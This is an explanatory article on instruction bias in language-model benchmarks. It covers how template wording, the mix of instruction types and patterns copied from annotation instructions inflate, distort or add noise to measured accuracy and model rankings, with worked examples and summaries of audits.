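# Instruction bias in evaluation sets: how the wording and mix of instructions distort measured accuracy of language models

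## What instruction bias is and how a test score comes about

Instruction bias is error in a language model's measured accuracy caused by which instructions the test contains and how they are worded. Developers measure language models, the systems behind chatbots, with evaluation sets, also called benchmarks. An evaluation set is a collection of questions or tasks with a procedure for marking the answers, and it usually produces a single percentage. That percentage depends on the test as well as the model, though people tend to read it as a property of the model alone. The same model will often get a different number of the same questions right when the request that precedes them is phrased differently.

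Small differences in score matter because people act on them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, note that comparisons between models are often decided by decimal differences. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a laboratory that trains small models on rival collections of text and keeps the collection whose model scores best. If that model leads only because of a quirk of the test, the laboratory then trains its large model on the wrong text.

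### From one item to a reported accuracy

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. In an invented problem of this sort, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls, and the question is how many remain. The answer is 22. The problem and its answer form an *item*, a single test case.

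The model receives each item inside an *instruction template*, a fixed text that tells it what to do and has a gap for the item. The *harness* is the software, together with its settings, that inserts the items into the template, presents them to the model and scores the answers. *Concepts & Architecture*, the guide to a widely used open-source harness called lm-evaluation-harness, describes the steps in order. The harness fills the template, sends the result to the model, cleans up the response with a filter, compares what is left with the correct answer, and combines the item scores into one number.

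The *scoring rule* is the procedure that marks the model's output right or wrong, and it can interact with the template in ways that are easy to miss. In an example from lm-evaluation-harness' *custom metrics and filters*, the template reads "Solve:", then the problem, then "Answer:" on a new line. The filter extracts the first run of digits from the response, and the item scores 1 if that number is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that replies "22" scores 1, but one that replies "6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 50 = 22" scores 0 because the first number in its reply is 6. If the template had asked for the number alone, both models might have scored 1 without being any better at arithmetic.

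Many tests score a model without having it write an answer. In *log-likelihood scoring*, the harness takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Suppose the problem about the rolls comes with four options: 22, 50, 72 and 122. For each option, the harness adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words), and it counts the item as correct if 22 has the highest total. The evaluator also chooses the template. It can leave out the options, so that the harness measures how well each one continues the question. It can also list them beside letters and have the harness compare the probabilities of "A" through "D", which also tests whether the model can match an answer to its letter. Each additional token lowers an option's total, which puts longer options at a disadvantage, so some evaluators divide the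 total by the number of characters. Qian and colleagues count eight such choices that go into a score, from the number of worked examples in the prompt to the way task scores are combined.

A summary or an essay has no single correct wording to match, so an evaluator can use an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, all published by 2024, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring and 17.1% used a judge. The judge has its own instruction, so the score depends on the wording of that instruction as well as the one given to the tested model. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five versions of a judge's instruction, including the default. The default agreed best with human raters in 5 to 24% of statistical resamples, compared with the 20% expected from picking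 one of the five at random.

The last step is averaging. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, divide any evaluation into selecting items, scoring them and aggregating the scores. For ordinary accuracy, the evaluator selects every item, scores each 1 or 0, and takes the mean. This gives more weight to subjects with more questions. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks*, MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subject tests, is averaged this way, so a subject with 200 questions counts four times as much as one with 50. If a model gets 90% on the larger subject and 60% on the smaller, the mean over questions is 84%, while the mean over subjects is 75%.

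### Three routes from instructions to the score

The mix of *instruction types* in an evaluation set affects the final percentage. An instruction type is a class of request, such as a short factual question, a summary or a format constraint ("answer in exactly three sentences"). Models are better at some types than at others, so a set full of their strong types yields a high score. Few builders choose the mix with the eventual use in mind. Items are a sample from a much larger pool of possible items, and Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took theirs solely from datasets that happened to be at hand, while another 27.0% did so in part. Some builders limit the imbalance. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, collected 1,616 language tasks of 76 types and tested models on at most 100 items from each test task. This evens out the tasks but not the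 types, because a type with many tasks still outweighs a type with few.

The wording of instructions can also distort a score, even when the mix is perfect. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) observed that the best-known benchmarks of the time, including MMLU, had only one instruction template per task, although people could phrase each task in many ways. In the paper's experiments, on models that are now old, the same model could rank first under one phrasing and last under an equivalent one.

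Two wordings are semantically equivalent if they ask for the same thing, though researchers define this slightly differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, require that a rewritten question ask for exactly the same information and that each version logically imply the other. Romanou and colleagues require only that the correct answer stay the same and that nothing needed to reach it be lost, so versions with typing errors or stray punctuation also qualify. A *paraphrase set* is a group of wordings that have passed such a check. A rewrite that adds a demand does not belong in the set. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of ratings by language models, treats a prompt with an extra criterion as a different instrument and describes the choice of admissible prompts as substantive rather than technical.

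No wording in a set of paraphrases is the correct one. A published benchmark uses the wording its builder happened to write, and users with the same need will write others. Experiments don't reliably identify a best wording either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found no version of the judge's instruction that was best across contexts.

The third route starts when the test is written. Benchmark builders often pay people to write the items and give them *annotation instructions*, which are directions with a few examples. Writers imitate the examples. If every sample question about the duration of events opens with "How long", most of the finished questions will too, and a model can do well on them without being able to handle "For how much time". *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra et al., 2022) traced such patterns through 14 benchmarks and introduced the phrase "instruction bias"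 for this effect alone. Here the phrase covers all three routes, because each makes measured accuracy depend on somebody's choice of instructions.

The narrow and wide senses overlap in practice. When contributors adapted an existing dataset, Wang and colleagues encouraged them to reuse the instructions given to its writers, reasoning that text sufficient for human writers would fully define the task. The same text can therefore shape the items and later serve as the model's instruction. If it includes the original examples, the model's prompt may contain the pattern that the writers copied.

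### One formula for the score

A short formula holds all of this together:

score = Σₜ wₜ × ( Σⱼ vₜⱼ × aₜⱼ )

Here t runs over the instruction types in the set and j over the wordings of each type. The accuracy aₜⱼ is the share of items of type t that the model gets right under wording j. The weight vₜⱼ is how much that wording counts within its type, and wₜ is how much the type counts overall. The weights wₜ add up to 1, as do the weights vₜⱼ within each type.

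In a typical benchmark, nobody chooses these weights. Each type has one template, so that wording gets v = 1 and every other wording gets 0. The type weights w depend on how many items of each type the builder managed to collect. Anyone who reports the plain accuracy therefore accepts, usually without examining it, a precise claim about which requests matter and how people phrase them.

Patterns copied from annotation instructions are harder to see in the formula because they affect the value of a. This value is an average over the items the writers produced, so if most of those items share a pattern, a is mainly the accuracy on that pattern. In principle, splitting the type into items with and without the pattern, each with its own weight and accuracy, would fix this.

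### Inflation, distortion and noise

Wrong weights can distort a score in three ways, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. An evaluation set contains 800 short factual questions and 200 requests with format constraints, with one wording for each type. The model's future users expect to send the two types equally often.

| | Factual questions | Format constraints | Score on the set (80/20) | Accuracy in use (50/50) |
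|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 82.0% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 84% | 66% | 80.4% | 75.0% |

*Inflation* means that the score exceeds the model's accuracy over the intended uses. That accuracy is calculated with the same formula as the score, but with the weights of real use instead of the weights of the test. Model A's score is 12 points too high and model B's is 5.4 points too high. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, on the exact questions in the set, and generalized accuracy, over the wider population of similar questions. Inflation as defined here also covers differences between that population and the intended uses. For example, a set made up only of factual questions could estimate accuracy on factual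 questions perfectly and still mislead a buyer who wants summaries.

Wording can also inflate a score, for instance when a developer tries twenty templates and reports the best result. It can lower a score too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model gives little indication of what the model could do with a suitable one. Under the same guidance, how strictly to standardise prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation, so an evaluator has to state the intended uses before judging whether a score is inflated.

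*Distortion* means a change in the gap between models or in their order. In the table, A leads by 1.6 points on the test but trails by 5 in use. Inflation can occur without distortion. If both scores had been 12 points too high, a buyer choosing between the models would still have chosen correctly, but a buyer who needed at least 80% accuracy would have been misled. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same distinction in statistical terms, between error that shifts every score up or down together and error that changes the order of the items being compared.

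Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models, identical except for their training text, under two defensible setups. The rank correlation between the two orderings, which runs from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical, was −0.6. Barring ties, this means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models switched order. The model trained on one corpus, MADLAD-400, came top under one setup and bottom under the other. Wording alone can't explain all of this, since the setups also differed in how they scored and averaged, and the models were tiny by current standards. But one of the differences was whether the template listed the answer options.

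*Noise* means that another, equally good wording would have produced a different score. Suppose an equally good paraphrase of the factual template lowers A's accuracy on those questions from 90% to 86%. A's overall score then falls from 82.0% to 78.8%. If B loses the same four points, the ranking stays the same and the wording has caused only noise. If B loses nothing, B now leads, and the wording has also caused distortion.

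The usual checks do not reveal this kind of noise. Rerunning the test with the same template shows how much the model's answers vary between runs, but the template's effect is the same each time, so close agreement between runs supports conclusions only about that prompt. Adding items narrows the margin of error, but only around the accuracy under that one wording. Romanou and colleagues point out that a single accuracy figure from a fixed prompt combines how hard the items are for the model with how easily rephrasing changes its answers. To separate the two, an evaluator has to test the model on the same items in several wordings.

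## Checking which kinds of instruction the set contains

An audit of the mix turns the type weights wₜ, which in most benchmarks simply follow from the item counts, into a decision. It has five steps:

1. State which use the score should predict: who will send requests to the model, and of what kinds.
2. Label every item by instruction type.
3. Compare each type's share of the set with its share of the intended use.
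4. Report accuracy separately for each type.
5. Reweight the per-type results to match the intended use, or resample the items so that the set itself matches it.

### One set, two rankings

Suppose a company wants an assistant for its office staff and finds a published evaluation set with three types of instruction. Short factual questions make up 70% of the set, summaries 20% and requests with a format constraint 10%. The company expects these types to make up 40%, 35% and 25% of what its staff send, respectively. The company and the two models below are invented, and the models are different from those in the earlier example.

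| | Factual questions | Summaries | Format constraints | Score on the set (70/20/10) | Score for the intended use (40/35/25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 40% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Model B | 82% | 74% | 58% | 78.0% | 73.2% |

Model A's score is 0.70 × 90 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 40 = 79.0 with the published set's weights and 0.40 × 90 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 67.0 with the company's. For the same answers, A leads by 1.0 point with the first weights and B leads by 6.2 points with the second. A is 8 points better than B on factual questions, but 14 points worse on summaries and 18 points worse on format constraints. Factual questions have 70% of the weight in the published set and only 40% in the company's weighting.

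### Stating the use and labelling the items

Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 55.2% chose items at least partly by defining a space of tasks and picking from it deliberately, which was the most common method. Filtering a larger collection by a rule was used in 46.2%, and random sampling from a defined space in 17.1%. Deliberate picking and filtering can cover all the right types and still get their proportions wrong. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% consisted entirely of tasks constructed for the purpose.

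When a new set reuses items from an earlier one, it can also reproduce the earlier set's mix, and 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reused items. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so accuracy on them doesn't predict accuracy on problems with large numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, because its readers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read.

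The statement of use has to be specific enough to give percentages. "General office work" is too vague, but a month of real requests is enough, if the builder can get one. *RealSWE* (2026) compared real users' requests to coding assistants with the prompts in two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from reported software problems. Of the real requests, 88% gave little more than the problem itself, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with only 7% of the benchmark prompts. Most of the real requests were casual, while 85% of prompts in one version of the benchmark and all of them in the other were formal. *RealSWE* concludes that such benchmarks probably overestimate performance in practice, which is plausible, though comparing percentages can't show by how much.

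Labelling by subject is not enough, because a model can be good at one kind of legal request, such as "Summarise this contract", and poor at another, such as "Is this clause enforceable?" *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) proposes six labels: task, answer format, use of tools, skill, subject and cultural specificity. The first three apply to a whole dataset at once, so an auditor would have to assign them item by item in a dataset that mixes short answers with summaries.

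One person can label a few hundred items by hand. For larger sets, researchers label the items with language models and then correct the labels. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this for LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one. The site was formerly called Chatbot Arena and has been called Arena since January 2026. A model first wrote a short description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts would be grouped by what they asked rather than by shared vocabulary. An algorithm sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters, and a stronger model arranged these under 53 broader categories and 8 top-level ones. The researchers then corrected the arrangement by moving 13% of the clusters by hand.

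Labels can still be wrong or too coarse. The LMArena data come with ten tags, and one prompt, which asks for five catchy brand names combining Lego and résumé building, is tagged for domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy but not for creativity. A correct label can also be too broad to reveal a gap. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches benchmarks for items matching a stated use. When the tool searched for items that request a particular answer format, 97% of the results were relevant for Markdown and 45% for YAML. Some of that difference may come from the search, but a builder who had only the label "format constraint" would not have seen it. IFEval, a well-known test of format constraints, also covers a narrow range of them.

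### What audits of well-known sets have found

Jung and colleagues examined 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI, so the site's ranking gives more weight to developers' requests than a ranking for the general public would. The votes measure preference rather than accuracy. On mathematics prompts where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters who picked a winner chose the right answer only 74% of the time. But the mix of prompts affects the ranking the same way it would affect an accuracy score, because common types count for more than rare ones.

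The data also contained many near-repeats. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner 79% of the time even though the two answers often barely differed. Another 205 prompts asked, with small changes of wording, how many r's are in "strawberry". The greetings make up roughly 1% of the data and the strawberry question about 0.15%, so neither could change an overall ranking much unless two models were almost tied. But in a category of a few hundred prompts, 205 copies of one question could decide the result. They would also make the error bars too narrow, because the usual calculation treats them as 205 separate pieces of evidence.

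A filter can unintentionally skew the mix of instructions. Arena-Hard, a smaller set drawn from the same website, keeps prompts that score highly for qualities such as difficulty. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, sorted its prompts into categories and found too many about coding. They attribute this to the filter, because a disproportionate share of the prompts that look hardest are about coding. AlpacaEval, another popular set at the time, contained mostly general chat and little medicine or law.

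Newer tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) have similar gaps. *TerminalWorld* (2026) compared 1,530 tasks derived from real command-line work with the 241 distinct tasks in the first two versions of Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench severely under-represented several routine parts of a developer's job, including managing cloud infrastructure and automating software releases.

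### Refusal tests

A further difficulty in testing whether models decline harmful requests is that a rare kind of request may be among the most serious. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, sorted the prompts from ten earlier refusal datasets into 44 categories of harm, using GPT-4 as the classifier and reviewing by hand any that did not fit. Fraud was heavily represented, with more than three times as many prompts as self-harm. The phrasing was also unbalanced, and in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, every prompt was a command.

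SORRY-Bench contains 440 requests, ten for each category, all phrased as commands, along with 20 rewritten versions of the whole set. When the commands were reworded as questions, six of the eight models tested complied less often, by up to 13 percentage points. Compliance varied more between categories. Across 56 models of that period, average compliance was around 10% for harassment and for crimes involving children, while most models readily gave legal advice. An overall refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how many items each category has. SORRY-Bench gives its categories equal shares, but with only ten requests in each, a single changed answer moves a category's rate by ten points.

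The later *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, also gives each hazard category an equal share but uses more prompts. It has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 per category. The larger number of prompts makes the rate for each category far more precise, but equal shares do not reflect how often people make such requests or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

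*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five recent safety datasets by similarity of meaning. GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm, so the shortage that Xie and colleagues found did not extend to every later set. Prompts in these two datasets were also far longer, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. The groups overlapped somewhat, and Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all five datasets equally, regardless of how likely each kind of request is in deployment.

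*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) is an audit that examines whether a refusal score measures a single thing. It uses the published results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests. Four of the suite's datasets concern refusal. On three of them, models passed 92 to 94% of items on average, so these datasets barely distinguish between models. The fourth, HarmBench, has 400 items, 100 of which ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Whether a model does so depends largely on what it memorised in training, which has little to do with its readiness to refuse dangerous requests.

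Stewart and colleagues then fitted statistical models to the pattern of passes and failures and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The best version with a single underlying ability had a prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests reached 0.258. A version with seven abilities based on the subject of the harm was only slightly better, at 0.255. In this dataset, three labels for the kind of request predicted results nearly as well as seven labels for its subject, which is some reason for an auditor to label by instruction type first.

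The single score also produced apparent differences between developers. On 13 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability passed at different rates. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched models by ability within each of the three types, only one item still showed a difference. Averaging over unlike requests could explain the apparent differences, but with 21 models from one developer and 11 from the other, they could not rule out real differences in particular areas.

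### How far the mix changes rankings

Jung and colleagues ranked the LMArena models within each category and compared the results with the overall ranking. The mix hardly matters for applied engineering, home maintenance and server administration, where the rank correlation with the overall order was above 0.93. For data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

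Some reshuffling is bound to happen by chance when a category has few votes. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, worked out how much of it the data can support. They took ten models from the same collection of votes and gave each a strength θ made up of a baseline and an adjustment for each of the ten tags on a prompt. For a prompt with tags x, the probability that a voter prefers model j to model i is

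P(j preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ(x) − θᵢ(x))))

They then calculated a confidence interval for each difference in strength. If the interval excludes zero, one model clearly beats the other. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, and its worst is ten minus the number it clearly beats. The table gives the estimated rank of four of the models on single-tag prompts, with the 95% interval in parentheses.

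| | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–8) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 2 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1–1) | 9 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova-pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (2–10) | 8 (1–10) |

Some of these changes in rank are well supported. Grok-4 is first for prompts that make specific demands and no better than sixth for problem solving. The difference is larger for combinations of tags. Grok-4 comes last on complex coding prompts and first on creative prompts, and in both cases the interval allows no other rank. Qwen-Max ranks second (1–3) on the complex coding prompts and ninth (4–10) on the creative ones. But many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. Amazon Nova-pro ranks eighth for problem solving, with an interval that runs from first to last. The figures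 for combinations also depend on the assumption that tag effects are additive, because the method sums the separate tag adjustments and does not estimate each combination directly.

Ranking models separately on each type of instruction takes an impractical number of votes when a type is rare. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, point out that only 0.6% of the prompts on the site concern SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which means collecting about a million votes in all. They instead trained language models on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models to read a prompt and predict how strong each of the 130 would be on it.

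Frick and colleagues tested the predictions in January 2025 with a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. If one model had been best on every kind of prompt, no router could have beaten it. Four routers of different sizes, each choosing among 34 models, all scored higher on the website than the best single model, over 8,616 comparisons. The top router scored 1,389, and the best single model scored 1,364. On the usual Elo scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of votes, so the gain was modest. They think the top router beat the larger ones by luck. When they compared the best router and the best single model on each one's weakest category, the gap grew to 51 points. The largest router also outscored every model in its pool on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, so the advantage isn't limited to what voters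 prefer.

### Choosing a remedy

An evaluator who finds that the mix is wrong has several options, which differ mainly in whether they require new items.

| Remedy | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling (fix the number of items per type, then draw within each type) | New items for rare types, and new model runs | Equal numbers per type may match nobody's use |
| Reweighting existing results | Almost nothing once the items have labels | Rare types get large weights and wide error bars; a missing type stays missing |
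| Table of accuracy per type | Almost nothing once the items have labels | Readers may treat small, chance differences as real |
| Weights chosen by the user | Published per-item results and a tool to combine them | Users may not know their own mix |

The invented example shows what the error bars do. Suppose the set has 1,000 items, so 700 factual questions, 200 summaries and 100 format constraints. If the items are independent, the 95% margin of error on a weighted score is approximately

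1.96 × √( Σₜ wₜ² × aₜ(1 − aₜ) / nₜ )

where nₜ is the number of items of type t. Model A's 90% on factual questions has a margin of 2.2 points either way, but its 40% on format constraints has a margin of 9.6. Moving from the 70/20/10 weights to 40/35/25 raises the margin on its overall score from 2.3 to 3.5 points, because more of the score now rests on the small groups.

Deleting surplus items until the mix is right would be worse than reweighting. The 100 format constraints have to make up a quarter of the new set, so only 400 items could stay, and the margin would grow to 4.2 points. Building a new set of 1,000 items in the right proportions would reduce it to 2.6. Reweighting is therefore the better choice when only the existing items are available, and new items of the rare types are worth adding when the decision is close. Here it isn't very close, because B leads by 6.2 points with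 a margin of about 4.9 if the two models' errors are independent. With 200 items in the same proportions, the margin would be about 10.9, and the evaluator could not tell which model was better. All these margins leave out the error from using few wordings.

Raju and colleagues used stratified sampling, aiming for about 100 prompts in each of 14 categories. They added more wherever a category fell short of 90 to 100, because with fewer prompts the LLM judge's variability made it hard to tell which model was better. On the full set of 1,573 prompts, 84% of the pairs among ten models had confidence intervals that did not overlap. For Elo ratings within single categories, the figure fell to between 51% and 67%. The full set's ranking had a correlation of 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.187 for Arena-Hard's. This is weak evidence for the balanced mix, because the full set's correlation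 fell to 0.079 with each of three other judges, and Chatbot Arena's own mix is skewed.

Finer types describe a use better but contain fewer items each. Jung and colleagues tried 100 to 600 clusters and found that the chance of two models' score ranges overlapping grew almost in proportion to the number of clusters. Frick and colleagues' method may ease this problem, since its predictions settled close to the directly measured ranking after 100 to 250 prompts, whereas separate rankings need thousands of votes. But they checked this on Chinese-language and mathematics prompts, which are large categories, and rare types seldom have a reliable ranking to check against.

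Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people select categories, weight each by importance, read sample prompts and see how the ranking changes. It helped the ten practitioners who tried it look beyond the overall ranking, but the study did not test whether they then chose better models.

### The objection that no weighting is neutral

Every average over instruction types gives each type a weight, and no weighting is neutral. Equal weights treat a type that users send once a year the same as one they send every hour, while weights based on frequency make a rare request for help with self-harm count for almost nothing. In a plain average, the weights depend on how many instructions of each type the set happens to contain. Nobody tuned those weights, but that is no reason to prefer them to an intended mix, even if the intended mix is a matter of opinion. If the evaluator states the weights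 and publishes the accuracy for each type, readers can see when the weights are wrong and correct them.

A developer who has seen the results can usually find a mix of instructions that ranks its own model first. Evaluators should therefore decide how much weight to give each kind of instruction, and record their reasons, before running any models.

Evaluators can also report how much the choice of mix matters. In the example, A leads under any mix with more than 69.2% factual questions, and B leads under any mix with less than 63.6%. Between those figures, the order depends on the split between summaries and format constraints. A company that expects about half its requests to be factual questions doesn't need exact proportions, because B has the higher weighted score either way. If one model led on all three types, no weighting could reverse the order. If some plausible uses favor A and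 others favor B, evaluators should say which users each model suits instead of giving a single ranking.

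## Checking the items for patterns copied from the writers' instructions

An evaluation set can have the right mix of instruction types and still be narrow within each type, because writers copy the examples in their annotation instructions. In the years before 2022, most benchmarks of language understanding came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The instructions for the 14 benchmarks that Parmar and colleagues studied gave these workers only 8.4 examples per task on average. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, point out that crowdworkers who want to earn more per hour also reuse the same patterns.

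Researchers already knew that crowdworkers leave *annotation artefacts*, regularities in the text that give away the answer. SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, is a well-known example. Its writers received a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. The false sentences often mention sleeping or contain the word "nobody". Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, trained a classifier on the written sentences without the captions. It labelled 72% of them correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, attributed such regularities to the habits of individual writers. Parmar and colleagues studied an earlier influence, the examples the writers were shown.

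### Finding the dominant pattern

The procedure needs only the annotation instructions, the items and a model's scores. The examples below come from the questions about how long events last in MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time.

1. Read the examples in the instructions and find sequences of two or more words that recur. MC-TACO's instructions have three examples, and all three begin "how long did".
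2. Merge sequences that mean nearly the same or share most of their words. "How long was" and "how long does" join the first, so the pattern becomes "How long" plus an auxiliary verb.
3. Keep the most frequent merged pattern as the *dominant pattern*.
4. Count it in the training and test items by matching text. It opens 87.6% of MC-TACO's test questions about duration.
5. Split the test items into those with the pattern and those without it.
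6. Compare the model's accuracy on the two parts.

On average across the 14 benchmarks, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of the instruction examples, 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a passage refers to, 4 of the 11 examples and 60% of the test questions asked for a name, as in "What is the name of...". Quoref is one of five benchmarks where the pattern was more common in the collected items than in the examples. Four of the five had ten or more examples, so a longer list of examples does not by itself prevent copying.

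These averages probably overstate the copying, because some of the patterns are ordinary English. In MultiRC, a reading test, the dominant pattern is "What" plus an auxiliary verb. It appears in 41.5% of the test questions but only one of the seven examples in the instructions. People would begin many questions with "What is" or "What did" whatever the instructions said. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, and contrast QASC's "What is" with the pattern in HotpotQA. But HotpotQA's pattern, as they define it, also covers questions that begin "What is". Their method also undercounts in one respect, because they counted one pattern per benchmark and only exact or nearly exact wordings, so they missed subtler copying.

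Their better evidence is a small experiment. Ten graduate students in language processing wrote five questions for each of two tasks, following the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions with and without the examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without. For "What is the name" in Quoref, the figures were 32% and 8%. Without examples, the students also used more distinct patterns, 10 instead of 4 for duration and 9 instead of 5 for Quoref. Each percentage is based on at most 50 questions, but the differences are large and in the same direction for both tasks. The experiment also shows how common a wording is when no examples prompt it, which for "how long" is already more than a third of the questions.

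### What the split test found

Parmar and colleagues then trained models on seven of the benchmarks, once on the pattern items alone and once on all the training items. For six of the seven, they used two language models, T5 and BART, each in a base and a large size (220 million and 770 million parameters for T5). For DROP, which tests arithmetic over paragraphs, they used a specialised model closer in size to the base T5. The table gives F1 scores for T5 and, on DROP, for the specialised model. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. In each cell, the first number is for test items with the pattern and the second is for items without it.

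| | Base, trained on pattern items | Base, trained on all items | Large, trained on pattern items | Large, trained on all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARIQ | 30.5 / 27.4 | 30.5 / 26.9 | 30.3 / 26.3 | 30.7 / 26.9 |
| DROP | 75.7 / 31.8 | 76.0 / 78.9 | – | – |
| MultiRC | 40.5 / 33.7 | 40.5 / 39.0 | 42.0 / 37.4 | 42.4 / 44.5 |
| PIQA | 20.7 / 15.0 | 20.7 / 19.8 | 21.8 / 15.3 | 21.9 / 20.6 |
| Quoref | 85.9 / 66.0 | 86.7 / 73.1 | 92.1 / 81.1 | 92.1 / 81.1 |
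| ROPES | 57.0 / 42.0 | 59.9 / 48.7 | 57.8 / 58.2 | 59.0 / 64.2 |
| SciQA | 80.7 / 79.7 | 80.6 / 80.2 | 82.8 / 81.9 | 82.8 / 82.9 |
| Average | 55.9 / 42.2 | 56.4 / 52.4 | 54.5 / 50.0 | 54.8 / 53.4 |

The paper reports the gaps as relative percentages, which are easy to misread as percentage points. For base models trained on all items, the 7.1% gap is the difference between 56.4 and 52.4, or 4.0 points. For large models, the 2.6% gap is 1.4 points. After training on pattern items alone, the gaps were 24.5% (13.7 points) for base models and 8.3% (4.5 points) for large ones.

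A few benchmarks account for much of these averages. On DROP, the gap is 44 points when the model trains only on pattern items, and there is no large-model result. Without DROP, the base models' average gap falls from 13.7 points to 8.6, so the advantage of size is smaller than it appears from the averages. When the model trains on all of DROP, it does 2.9 points better on the items without the pattern. For the large models trained on all items, the whole average gap comes from Quoref. On the other five benchmarks together, those models did slightly better on items without the pattern.

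Some of the gaps could also be due to chance. The ROPES test set has only 42 items with the pattern, so the margin of error on its 11-point gap for T5-base is up to about 17 points. Quoref has 1,451 test items with the pattern and 967 without, and its gap of 13.6 points is far outside the margin of about 3 points. Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to the patterns, but BART's average gap was 4.9 points in both sizes when the models trained on all items.

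The gap alone does not give the effect on the published score, which also depends on how over-represented the pattern is. Let p be the pattern's share of the test items and q its share of the questions in real use, and let a₁ and a₂ be the model's scores with and without the pattern. Then

inflation = (p − q) × (a₁ − a₂)

For T5-base on Quoref, p is 0.60 and the gap is 13.6 points. If q were 0.08, the share among the students who saw no examples, the published score would be about 7 points too high. Quoref is the most extreme of the seven benchmarks. Averaged over all seven, the inflation for base models would be only about 2 points, even if nobody used the dominant patterns in practice.

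### Unfamiliar questions or harder ones

Parmar and colleagues interpret the gaps as a failure to generalise beyond the pattern, but questions that ask for a name may be easier than the other questions in Quoref. The formula gives the same inflation in either case, since too many easy items raise a score just as too many familiar ones do, but the cause matters for judging what the model has learned.

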